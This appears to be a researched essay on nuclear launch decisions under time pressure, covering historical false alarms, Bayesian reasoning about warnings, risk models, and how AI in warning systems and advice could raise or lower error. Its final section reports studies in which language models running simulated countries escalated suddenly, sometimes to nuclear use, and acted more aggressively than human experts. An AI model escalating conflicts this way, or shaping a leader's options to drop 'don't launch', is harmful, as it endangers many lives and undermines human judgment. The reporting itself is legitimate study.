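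Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, argued that a false alarm is dangerous when a leader believes that waiting an hour, or even a few minutes, would be disastrous. Good warning systems and forces that can survive an attack both allow a country to retaliate, but only surviving forces allow it to wait for better evidence. Schelling's example was keeping some bombers in the air at all times. This might cause more accidents but make an accidental war less likely, because a government with bombers safely airborne has less need to react to an ambiguous warning.

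Let *C* be the harm of launching by mistake and *V* the benefit of launching the missiles before a real attack destroys them. Launching makes sense only if the chance that the attack is real exceeds *C* / (*C* + *V*). If *C* is 1,000, a country with plenty of submarines might put *V* at only 10, so it should be more than 99% sure before launching. The threshold falls to 50% for a country that puts *V* at 1,000, as it might if its whole arsenal were in silos.

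### Whether decision time is shrinking

A missile flight between continents took about half an hour in 1957 and still does, so the claim by many writers on nuclear weapons and AI that decision time is shrinking is wrong for these missiles. The large reduction came when missiles replaced bombers, which needed hours. The threat from submarines is also old, as the 1968 document shows. If decision time is shrinking now, the cause must be something more specific.

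A submarine can shorten a missile's flight by firing it on a low trajectory. At a launch angle of 15 degrees, the formula gives about five and a half minutes for 2,000 km, roughly half the time at 45 degrees. The missile has to travel about 40% faster, but one built for intercontinental range can reach that speed. It also spends longer in the atmosphere, which heats the warhead and makes it less accurate. The loss of accuracy matters a great deal against a hardened silo but little against a city or an airfield. A navy that wanted to rely on such shots would have to test them, and other countries could watch the tests.

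Stealthy cruise missiles fly like small aircraft, and at 900 km an hour one would need more than two hours to cover 2,000 km. But Blair expected that Russian ones fired from submarines off the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected. The president would then have no time to decide before impact, though there would also be no warning to misjudge. A few such missiles could kill the country's leaders, but destroying hundreds of silos with them would need a much larger operation that stayed secret throughout. The greater effect may be that leaders who know they could miss an attack take doubtful signs more seriously.

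Hypersonic gliders are the weapons people mention most often. A rocket lifts the glider, which then manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Cortino and Murphy expect these weapons to shorten decision time, and Chambers and colleagues think they may. Cameron Tracy and David Wright disputed part of this in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (2020). They calculated that air resistance makes gliders slower over intercontinental distances than ballistic missiles on low trajectories, and that existing satellites could detect gliders for most of the flight.

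Gliders may still delay radar confirmation of a satellite warning. Because of the Earth's curve, a ground radar can detect a warhead 1,000 km up from about 3,400 km away, but a glider 50 km up from only about 800 km. At 6 km a second, the warhead would cover its distance in around nine minutes and the glider in about two. The satellite still reports the launch on time, but if the glider's route keeps it out of radar range until near the end of its flight, confirmation may come too late to be useful.

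A fast-moving conventional war could also leave less time to decide. Chambers and colleagues write that fighting might damage the sensors officers need to check a warning. If an opponent had already used a few nuclear weapons in a regional war, the president might feel pressure to respond before the military situation got worse, though they expect this pressure to build over hours or days. But a government that sees war coming can send more submarines to sea and disperse its bombers, which makes its silo missiles less important.

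The claim that time is shrinking is therefore strongest for attacks on a capital and for confirming unusual weapons, and weakest for the large intercontinental attack people usually imagine. AI might even save some time, as former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued in a debate reported in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*. If software cut three minutes from the nine that pass before the briefing Blair describes, the president would have ten minutes instead of seven, provided the faster assessment was just as reliable.

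### How officers caught four false alarms

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Someone had loaded a test scenario into the live warning system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and learned that none had detected any missiles. The alarm lasted about six minutes, during which fighters took off to look for attackers.

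A faulty computer chip caused the next serious alarm, in the early hours of 3 June 1980. Displays showed two incoming missiles, then more than two hundred, and bomber crews started their engines. The numbers kept changing and differed between command posts, and the sensors had again detected nothing. Officers recognised the error within minutes, but the false alarm recurred three days later, before engineers had found the chip.

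Robert Gates, later the US defence secretary, described in his memoirs how one of these alarms nearly reached the president. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 220 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when the aide told him that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates dated this to November 1979, but the alarm that month happened in mid-morning Washington time, so the story fits June 1980 better.

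The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to check. Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a satellite warning centre near Moscow when the system reported one American launch and then four more. Real missiles would still have been below the horizon, where ground radars could not detect them. Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system. He reported a false alarm before he could be sure, and about fifteen minutes later the radars confirmed that no missiles were coming. Investigators concluded that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

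Much of this story comes from Petrov himself. He had no authority to launch anything, and officers above him might also have waited for the radars. But he had to judge the alarm before the independent evidence arrived, and he relied mostly on what he thought an American attack would look like.

The equipment worked correctly in the Russian false alarm of 25 January 1995. Norwegian and American scientists had launched a large rocket from Norway to study the northern lights, and a Russian radar crew thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the crew. Officers alerted President Boris Yeltsin through the briefcase that connects Russian leaders to the nuclear command system. The officers tracked the rocket for several minutes until its path showed that it was not heading for Russia. It came down near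 Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. Some analysts suspect that officials exaggerated the danger.

Chambers and colleagues point out that officers identified every false missile warning in the United States before the president had to decide whether to respond, and that engineers have since added safeguards. They think a massive American launch when there is no threat is extremely unlikely, and that misjudging a real attack in the middle of a war is the greater danger. Their critics reply that the false alarms happened when nobody was expecting war, and nobody knows how the same officers would have interpreted the same warnings during the Cuban missile crisis.

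### What a warning is worth

Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows why the chance that a warning is real depends so much on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose a sensor detects 99% of real attacks and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false alarm on any day without one. Suppose also that, in calm times, the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million. Over 100 million such days, the sensor would detect 99 of 100 attacks and give about 100,000 false alarms, so a warning would mean only about a 0.1% chance of a real attack.

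In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might be 1 in 1,000 a day. Over 100,000 such days, there would again be 100 attacks and 99 correct warnings, but only about 100 false alarms. A warning from the same sensor would then mean about a 50% chance of attack.

A country that should be 99% sure before launching would wait whether the warning came in calm times or in a crisis. A country with only vulnerable missiles and a threshold of 50% would ignore the warning in calm times but might launch in a crisis.

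People easily confuse a sensor's accuracy with the chance that its warning is true. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* recounts that in 1960 an American early-warning system mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile attack, which it reported with "99.9% certainty".

A second sensor helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first one's. Each warning then multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.99 / 0.001, or 990. If a second sensor with the same accuracy also reports an attack, the probability of an attack rises from 0.1% to about 50% in calm times, and from 50% to about 99.9% in a crisis. But if both sensors share the fault that caused the first false alarm, the second warning adds no evidence of an attack. In 1979, several command posts showed the same false attack because they were all receiving the same test data.

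Most pairs of sensors fall in between. If one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms comes from a fault that also affects the second, two warnings in calm times mean only about a 1% chance of attack instead of 50%. In a crisis they mean about 91% instead of 99.9%, so a country that requires 99% should still wait. The American requirement for two different kinds of sensor makes shared faults less likely, but it would not have shown that the 1995 Russian alarm was false, because there was a real rocket and any working sensor would have confirmed it.

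A second sensor also helps when it detects nothing. If it reports nothing when it should be able to detect an attack, the probability that the attack is real falls in a crisis from 50% to about 1%. In Blair's timeline, the ground radars detect the missiles between minutes 10 and 15. An empty radar screen is therefore strong evidence of a false alarm at minute 15 but no evidence either way at minute 5, so a decision forced at minute 5 would have to be made without that evidence.

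Warning officers already make an informal version of this calculation. Chambers and colleagues list the international situation among the things analysts consider when judging whether a warning is false. This is sensible, but it makes the safeguard weakest during a crisis, when a mistake is most likely to lead to war. Any misperception of the opponent also affects the judgment. An officer who had believed the predictions of the KGB's computer model in 1983 would have found the five missiles reported to Petrov much more convincing.

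The numbers in this example are invented. Nobody has measured how well warning systems detect a large nuclear attack, and the daily chance of an attack in a crisis is a guess.

### Estimates of the yearly risk

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate how often a false alarm would lead the United States or Russia to launch. They built a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must occur together for a system to fail, and modelled both sides' procedures on the American ones. Warning officers hold a routine conference when a signal is unexplained. If a second kind of sensor seems to confirm the signal, the officers hold a threat assessment conference. If they become confident that the attack is real, they call a missile attack conference, which includes the president.

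They took the frequency of false alarms from American records for 1977 to 1983. Those years each had between 43 and 255 routine conferences, and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. They took one severe crisis every fifty years as the most likely rate and assumed that each would last 13 to 30 days. They also assumed that both countries normally require evidence from two kinds of sensor before considering a launch, but accept evidence from one kind in a crisis, which gives leaders more time and makes errors more likely.

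| Assumption about calm periods | Median yearly risk | Mean yearly risk | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader might launch on a false alarm | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| No leader would launch on a false alarm | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

With their inputs, the two countries are in a crisis less than 0.2% of the time, yet crises account for about half of the mean risk in the first row.

The ranges are so wide partly because there is little history to learn from. To estimate the chance that a leader would launch on a false alarm, Barrett and colleagues first treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update on the record of past alarms. After *n* alarms without a launch, the average estimate of that chance is 1 / (*n* + 2), which is one in eight after six alarms and one in a hundred after 98. Someone who initially assumed that leaders were more cautious would get a much lower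 figure.

The long peace makes the high end of the range unlikely. If the yearly risk were 7%, the chance of getting through forty years without such a war would be under 6%. At the median estimate of 0.9%, it would be about 70%, so the record is consistent with that estimate. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to pay more attention to the ranges and trends than to any single number. They think some of their inputs are probably too high, but they also left out many ways the system could fail.

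Some of the inputs are dated. Warning technology has changed since 1983, and Barrett and colleagues wrote when the United States and Russia were not actively threatening each other. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes US tensions with Russia, China and North Korea as serious enough to make a major conventional war a realistic possibility. If severe crises now occur more often than once every fifty years, the risk from them is also higher.

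The model is more useful for comparing policies. Barrett and colleagues considered what would happen if missile submarines stayed far enough from the other country's coast that their missiles took as long to arrive as land-based ones. If both countries did this, and each believed the other was doing it, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If only one did, the risk would fall to 0.5%. Keeping both countries' forces off alert half the time would also cut it only to 0.5%.

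Moving the submarines helps because officers have longer to find the error. The model assumes that the time to resolve a routine alarm is exponentially distributed, so the fraction still unresolved after *w* minutes is *e* to the power −*w* / *y*, where *y* is the average. If the average were two minutes, 37% of alarms would still be unresolved after two minutes, 3% after seven, and 0.7% after ten. More real alarms may stay unresolved than this formula predicts. It assumes that each further minute is as likely as the last to expose the error, but an error that has survived every quick check may be one that the remaining checks cannot find.

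### Judgment with minutes left

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist, and Moritz Kütt, an arms-control researcher, built a virtual-reality simulation to see what people do when they have to make this decision. They named it *The Nuclear Biscuit*, after the nickname for the card that carries the president's codes. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, they ran it between September and December 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington.

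Each participant plays the president and learns of an incoming nuclear attack. They have only minutes to decide whether to retaliate before the attack destroys America's land-based missiles, and briefers offer them three options. *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's interview with Weiner, reports that two-thirds of participants launched, even when the briefers had warned them that the alarm might be false. Weiner told Riles that under pressure people fell back on familiar military language and focused on saving the missiles instead of lives.

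In a 2021 press report, reposted by the International Society for Presence Research as *15 minutes to save the world*, Kütt said that most people had chosen an escalatory option and "only very few decided not to respond". That is hard to reconcile with a third of participants declining to launch, but he was speaking before the study was complete. Weiner added that participants wished they knew more but felt they had to decide anyway.

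These results are evidence against the idea that people given a doubtful warning will naturally wait, but weaker evidence about the effect of time pressure. Participants had only minutes, so we can't tell from the two-thirds figure how many would have launched with an hour to think. They also knew that nobody would die. A real president would have far more to fear from a mistake, but would also face a far more frightening warning. Weiner and Kütt (2025) have deposited transcripts of the simulations and follow-up interviews in *Nuclear Biscuit*, so other researchers can examine how people explained their choices.

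Some participants may have launched because not launching wasn't listed as an option. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a later survey experiment in which Weiner gave some people a list of nuclear options and gave others the same list with "don't launch" added. More people declined to launch when the list included that option. Many of those who switched would otherwise have chosen the strike with the fewest casualties. Weiner thinks they already wanted to refuse but did not see it as a choice.

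Adding strike options can make people more willing to use nuclear weapons. Paul Slovic, a psychologist, and Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at Strategic Command, asked people about using nuclear weapons in an imaginary war with Iran. When they offered a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians beside one that would kill two million, some people who had earlier refused to strike chose the smaller one because it looked acceptable by comparison.

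A president with seven minutes to decide will probably choose from the options on the page, because there is little time to ask for a different list. *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, by Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, recommends printing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" beside the strike options, in the same format. The surveys did not test decisions under time pressure, so they cannot show how much this would help in a real alarm, but the change would cost almost nothing and take none of the president's time.

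## How AI in warning and advice could worsen or correct human error

By the time a president hears of a missile warning, officers and software have already sorted the signals, decided which ones matter and prepared a list of options. AI could make each of these steps better or worse. The effect depends largely on the kind of AI, because the programs that help officers detect missiles today have little in common with a chatbot.

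### What AI the nuclear forces use now

In a rule-based program, engineers write the rules. For example, the program might report a launch when an infrared sensor detects a heat source that is brighter than a set level and climbing fast. A machine-learning classifier learns its rules from thousands of examples labelled "missile" or "not a missile". A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from huge amounts of text to produce text, so it could summarise intelligence reports or draft a list of options.

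| Software | Use in or near US nuclear command | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based programs | Detecting launches, tracking missiles, merging sensor data | In service for decades |
| Machine-learning filter for false missile tracks | Sorting satellite detections | In development in 2024 and due to enter service in 2025 |
| Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Merging video, radar, satellite and intelligence data | The Pentagon asked companies for proposals in September 2026 |
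| Language models | Possibly summaries, planning and advice | No confirmed use |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of 30 specialists from government, universities and think tanks. According to the Federation, the United States uses rule-based AI in several parts of its nuclear forces and is probably exploring machine learning, but whether it is considering language models is unclear. Mishra and Reiner write that language-processing software often helps analyse communications in nuclear command. Such software includes programs much older and simpler than ChatGPT, so their statement doesn't show that nuclear command uses language models.

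The best-documented machine-learning project is a filter that Northrop Grumman, a defence company, developed for the US Space Force's missile-warning satellites. C4ISRNET, a military technology news site, reported in January 2024 that Space Force staff track thousands of possible missile incidents each month. The filter compares each object's speed, shape and altitude with those of known missiles and marks the tracks that look false. An operator makes the final decision. Reim reports in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that there are about 1,200 false alarms for each real launch. The 80% reduction in the title seems to be the company's own figure. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, budgeted $5.4 million for the project and planned to accept the software by March 2025, though this does not show that the filter entered service.

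The Synthesis Engine is at an earlier stage. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes a request for software that would display results within five seconds of receiving data and send alerts with confidence scores. The alerts could go to an analyst or directly into automated processes. The project covers threats in space and missile defence, in which commanders have to decide quickly which missiles to intercept. The option to automate is therefore not a plan to automate nuclear retaliation.

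The Pentagon seems to be adopting AI faster in some other areas than in nuclear command. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" to intelligence analysis, planning and office work, although some AI is going into the cybersecurity of nuclear networks. One obstacle, according to participants in the Federation's workshop, is that much of the American nuclear command system is too old to run modern AI. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, describes a slow replacement of analogue equipment with digital, which will remove that obstacle. In Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*, Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, lists the integration of AI among the military's current modernisation efforts.

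### Training on attacks that never happened

A classifier would have to be trained on simulated nuclear missile attacks because there are no real ones to learn from. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on new technologies at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that this makes flaws in the software more likely. He and Schwartz also ran the experiments on automated threats.

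The lack of data is a smaller problem for detecting a missile than for recognising an attack. Countries test missiles and fire them in wars, and Northrop trained its filter on real-world data. But a test launch doesn't show what several hundred missiles would look like in the middle of a war, with some radars destroyed and others jammed. The software has to learn that from simulations, which depend on what their designers imagined. If every simulated attack begins with a huge salvo, the software may learn to dismiss a small one. In 1983 Petrov dismissed a warning of a small salvo because he expected a real attack to be huge. He was right to dismiss it, but he knew that he was making an assumption.

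Even a perfect missile detector could not distinguish an attack from a harmless launch, such as that of a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. Agahi (2026) argues in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that judging whether a launch is a threat requires political and military context that AI may lack.

### What a confidence score means

A classifier usually gives a confidence score with each answer. If the scores are well calibrated, about 99 of every 100 tracks that score 99% are real missiles. The scores stay calibrated only if the tracks resemble the training examples and contain about the same share of real missiles.

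Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of missiles and false tracks, and it gives a new track a score of 99%. In the training data, that score meant odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a real missile. If false tracks outnumber missiles by 1,200 to 1 in service, the odds are 99 to 1,200, or a probability of about 8%. Engineers can correct the score for ordinary launches because they know how common those are, but not for nuclear attacks, because nobody knows how likely one is.

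Unfamiliar signals cause a different error, because a program that can only answer "missile" or "not a missile" has to fit them into one of the two. Readings from sunlight on high clouds, a new kind of rocket or a failing sensor may resemble the missile examples in the training data much more than the other examples, and so get a high missile score, even though the training data included no such case. Engineers can add a third answer, "unknown", but the program then has to learn what counts as unfamiliar, and it can get that wrong too.

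Rule-based programs also make confident errors. The satellite system that misled Petrov's centre used no machine learning. But once investigators know which rule failed, they can change it and predict the effect. To correct a classifier, engineers usually add examples and retrain it, which may alter how it handles other signals.

### Checking the software in a few minutes

Mishra and Reiner write that nuclear planners have historically preferred software whose logic people can follow and verify. A modern neural network may pass its data through hundreds of layers of calculation. A warning officer with two or three minutes cannot work through them, and would learn little from them even with more time.

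An officer can still check an AI system's assessment against the sensors, as officers checked warnings during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Software that merges all the data into one picture could make this harder by hiding disagreements between sensors. Suppose the satellites report an attack and the radars, which should be able to detect it by then, report nothing. That disagreement is a strong reason to doubt the warning, but an officer who sees only "attack: 70% likely" would not know about it. The officer might also treat the 70% figure as independent confirmation of the satellite report, although it is partly based on that report.

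Designers could avoid this by showing each sensor's reading beside the combined result. The same software could also point out when the readings conflict. Agahi describes programs that search sensor readings for unusual patterns that suggest a fault. These would be useful because faulty equipment has caused several nuclear false alarms.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In a 1999 experiment that Horowitz cites, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some students had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. When the aid failed to report a problem, they noticed it about 59% of the time, while students without an aid noticed the same problems about 97% of the time. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students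 followed it in roughly two-thirds of cases, even though their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

In a study published in 2024, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a military task that involved identifying aircraft. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore make officers more likely to accept a false warning than no course would.

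Neither experiment closely resembles a nuclear warning. The students and survey participants had nothing like a warning officer's training, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The fear of causing a war might make an officer check more carefully, but a lack of time would make checking harder. Still, real military crews have made similar errors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people, after the system had classified the aircraft as enemy missiles. Horowitz attributes these deaths partly to the crews' false confidence in the system.

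Practice with computer errors seems to help. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced the computer's errors during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but not thoroughly enough to remove the risk. The study was small, but instructors in a warning centre could easily copy the method by putting occasional software errors into exercises.

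National leaders would be harder to train. Some participants in the Federation's workshop expected them to distrust AI because they tend to be older. Others said leaders often accept it more readily than their staff do. If the second group is right, a president might give a confidence score more weight than it would get from the officers who know how the software produces it.

### When fewer alarms lead to more mistakes

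A filter can reduce the number of false alarms and still increase the number that people believe. Suppose a warning centre has ten serious false alarms a year, and officers mistake 1% of them for real attacks. On average, they believe a false alarm once every ten years (10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year). New software cuts the false alarms to two a year, but officers trust it so much that they believe 10% of those that remain. They now believe a false alarm once every five years on average (2 × 0.1 = 0.2 a year).

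The software in this example removes 80% of the alarms, so it reduces accepted errors only if the acceptance rate rises less than fivefold. If the rate rises from 1% to 5%, the two remaining alarms a year lead to 0.1 accepted errors, the same as the original ten.

The acceptance rate can rise even if officers become no more trusting, because software tends to remove the easiest alarms first. Suppose eight of the original ten alarms are so obviously false that nobody would believe them, and officers accept each of the other two 5% of the time. If the software removes the eight easy ones, officers have less work, but they still accept an average of 0.1 false alarms a year. To reduce that number, the software has to catch the false alarms that officers might believe.

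Fewer alarms could also make officers more careful. If they have more time for each alarm and the acceptance rate falls to 0.5%, two alarms a year would lead to 0.01 accepted errors a year, a tenth of the original number. All these figures are invented, and there are no public figures for how often officers accept a false alarm with or without such software. Northrop's 80% also refers to routine satellite tracks, and operators dismiss nearly all of those long before anyone considers calling the president.

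A filter can also mark a real missile as false. Northrop's design guards against this by leaving the decision to the operator. But the students in the 1999 experiment often missed problems that the aid did not report, and an operator who has seen the filter correctly reject thousands of tracks may stop looking closely at the ones it rejects. Missing a real missile matters less for a country that can safely wait and retaliate after an attack than for one that relies on launching before the warheads arrive.

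### Summaries and lists of options

A language model would affect a decision differently, by determining what a leader reads. A program that drafts the list of options could leave out "don't launch", or make it look like a failure to act. In Weiner's survey experiment, leaving out that option made people more likely to choose a strike. The Federation's workshop participants ranked planning, targeting and advice to decision-makers among the riskier uses of AI. Most agreed that psychologists should study how the wording and order of options affect people.

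Summaries can also remove the information a leader needs to judge the evidence. Suppose seven of ten intelligence reports point to an attack, but all seven rely on the same intercepted message. Summarizing the ten reports as "most indicate an attack" would be accurate but very misleading. People make this kind of mistake too, as KGB headquarters did with its RYaN reports.

A human aide might write the same summary. The leader can ask either the aide or a language model where the reports came from, but the model may give a fluent answer that is wrong. To check the answer, someone would have to read the original reports, which is the work the model was supposed to save. With a day to spare this is a minor problem, but a president with seven minutes would probably have to rely on the summary.

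### Faster conventional wars

AI outside the nuclear system could also make nuclear decisions more hurried. Armed forces want AI partly to find and attack targets faster than the enemy can respond. Horowitz warns that leaders who fear a very quick defeat in a conventional war may turn to launch on warning or predelegation because they doubt they will have time for a considered decision later.

Suppose a government would consider using nuclear weapons after losing 200 of its radars, airfields and command posts. An enemy that destroys 20 a day would bring it to that point in ten days, while one that destroys 100 a day would do so in two. The faster attack leaves the government eight fewer days to negotiate, though it still has days rather than minutes. The danger is greater if conventional and nuclear forces share radars and communications, because the government may also be losing its ability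 to check a nuclear warning.

Horowitz also gives the counterargument that nuclear states already plan for losing a conventional war, so a rapid defeat would not necessarily surprise them into using nuclear weapons.

Agahi writes that the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets in the 2026 war against Iran, which greatly reduced the time needed. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi presents this as a warning about acting on AI-generated assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them. The strike does not by itself prove that software made the mistake, since a person working from the same intelligence might have chosen the same target. But faster targeting gives people fewer chances to notice that the intelligence is wrong.

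*The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, Daniel Boguslaw's article in The New Republic, discusses "left of launch" operations, which use cyberattacks, sabotage or air strikes to stop missiles before they leave the ground. Boguslaw argues that the military is increasingly using AI to predict launches, and that this could encourage pre-emptive strikes. A prediction is much weaker evidence than a detected launch. A state that fears attack may send its mobile missiles out of their garages to protect them, which can look just like preparation to fire. An opponent that predicts a launch and attacks the missiles may start the war it was trying to prevent.

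### The case that AI steadies deterrence

If software sorts data faster, leaders have more time to decide, and Horowitz suggests they could use it to think more deliberately. The gain is limited to the time people now spend sorting and checking data. Software cannot make a missile rise above a radar's horizon sooner, so a president who wants radar confirmation still has to wait. Some participants in the Federation's workshop also feared that a rapid analysis would encourage a rapid decision, leaving leaders with less time. The Federation recommends comparing AI with other ways of gaining time. For example, keeping missile submarines further from the other side's coast, which Barrett and colleagues considered, would give both sides extra minutes without new software.

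Better classifiers could also prevent some false alarms. Agahi's example is software that compares the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. In June 1980, when a faulty chip made the displayed number of incoming missiles fluctuate, a program that checked whether the numbers were physically possible could have flagged the problem immediately. A few fixed rules would have been enough for that check, and easier to test than machine learning.

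Software also doesn't get tired, angry or frightened, so a classifier gives the same reading at three in the morning as at noon. Horowitz notes that tired, angry or badly trained people make mistakes that cost lives. This consistency is an advantage in a warning centre, where staff spend years waiting for an attack that has never happened. It helps less with the final decision, because the leader who receives the reading can still panic.

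In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), the RAND researcher Edward Geist argued that AI could help a defender hide and deceive, as well as help an attacker find and destroy hidden missiles, as many people fear. The defender's use of AI would leave an attacker less sure of success. Suppose a state has 50 mobile missile launchers, and the attacker has 100 missiles that each destroy whatever they hit. If the attacker can locate every launcher, it can destroy them all. If the defender adds 200 decoys that the attacker can't distinguish from the launchers, 100 missiles aimed at random would destroy about 20 launchers and leave about 30.

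The launchers' movement adds to the uncertainty. Horowitz points out that an attacker has to find the launchers, pass on their positions and then reach them before they move. A launcher travelling at 40 km an hour for 15 minutes could be anywhere within 10 km of where the attacker last saw it, an area of more than 300 square kilometres. Continuous tracking by drones could reduce that area, but the attacker would need to track nearly every launcher at once. Horowitz expects that underwater drones will have difficulty tracking submarines continuously, because battery power is limited and communicating under water is hard.

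Geist's argument is persuasive for a deliberate first strike, because an attacker who is unsure of success has a good reason to hold back. Uncertainty is less helpful when a government is deciding whether it is under attack. If both sides use decoys and false signals to protect their missiles, each will also find it harder to see that the other is not preparing to attack.

Finally, optimists argue that militaries have little reason to hand the launch decision to AI. Horowitz stresses that armed forces want their weapons to work, test them strictly and like to keep control of them, and that leaders want to control escalation themselves. American policy also favours human control. Hays cites a law passed for the 2025 financial year stating that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's decision.

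These incentives strongly discourage automated launch but do much less to discourage software that only advises, which armed forces already use and want more of. Herbert Lin, a specialist in technology and security policy at Stanford University, proposed in 2025 that people weigh the costs and benefits of using AI with nuclear weapons. The balance varies greatly between uses. Participants in the Federation's workshop saw little danger in software that predicts when equipment will need repair, because engineers have real data to train it on and time to check its answers. Neither is available for software that predicts how an enemy leader will behave.

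### How trust in AI may change

Pessimists fear that people will trust AI too much, but some of the benefits optimists expect depend on people trusting it enough. Horowitz thinks both groups could be right at different times. In his model, people first overestimate a new technology because they have heard exciting claims and have little experience of its limits. Automation bias is most dangerous at this stage. After accidents and disappointments, people trust the technology too little, even as it improves. With more experience, their trust eventually matches how well it works.

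Horowitz's example of too little trust comes from the American Civil War. Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles, which soldiers knew well, to breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already reliable, and this probably made their army less effective. Officers in a warning centre who distrust good software might similarly ignore it when it correctly identifies a false alarm. Suppose there are ten false alarms a year, the software can explain nine of them, and officers accept an unexplained alarm as real 1% of the time. They would make an average of 0.01 errors a year if they believed the software and 0.1 if they ignored it. Horowitz adds that slightly too much distrust may still be useful as protection against automation bias.

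He acknowledges that there is little evidence and that even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability is hard to make. He also notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a period of inflated expectations.

Warning officers' trust in software might also never match its performance. People learn how far to trust a weather forecast by seeing the next day's weather, but these officers see very few serious alarms. If software gave the wrong answer in 5% of serious alarms, and a centre had two a year, there would be about a 36% chance of no errors in ten years. After ten years without an error, the officers might reasonably conclude that the software never fails. Engineers would also have retrained it several times by then to recognise new missiles, so some of the officers' experience would be with versions no longer in use. Exercises can supply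 more examples, but they have the same weakness as simulated training data.

### Which states will take the risk

Horowitz's other main claim is that states confident in their second-strike capability will take fewer risks with AI. A country that can still retaliate after being hit gains little by detecting an attack a minute sooner. One that might lose all its missiles in a first strike may accept less reliable software to gain speed. Horowitz suggests that this could make automation more tempting to North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former American arms-control officials, includes the similar claim that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not.

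The type of government may matter too. Horowitz argues that an autocrat who fears disloyal officers might prefer software, because it would leave fewer people who could refuse an order. An autocrat might also dislike giving up control to a machine, but Horowitz thinks distrust of soldiers could eventually outweigh this reluctance.

A state's confidence in its second strike also depends on what its opponents do. If the United States used AI to track another country's mobile missiles more closely, that country's leaders might respond by relying on faster but less reliable warning software. American cities would then be in more danger from that country's false alarms, even if every American system worked perfectly.

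Russia is hard to fit into the argument that insecure states take more risks with automation. It has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, yet in 2018 President Putin announced an uncrewed, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, now called Poseidon. The United States, by contrast, chose to keep crews on its new B-21 bomber. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest to its weakness in conventional forces, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but the theory can't be tested if researchers infer a state's insecurity from the risks it takes. They would need evidence of how secure leaders felt before they chose the technology, and governments keep most of that evidence secret.

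## What language models do in simulated nuclear crises

Governments keep most of the evidence about their nuclear decisions secret. Language models are easier to study because researchers can run one through an invented crisis many times and read everything it writes. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two early studies from 2024. In the first, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries in a wargame. Most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In the second, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', and they shifted when details of the scenario changed.

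Two studies from 2026 give newer models harder tests, one using long games and the other repeated questions. Unlike Lamparth's study, neither compares the models with human players.

### A crisis game for three models

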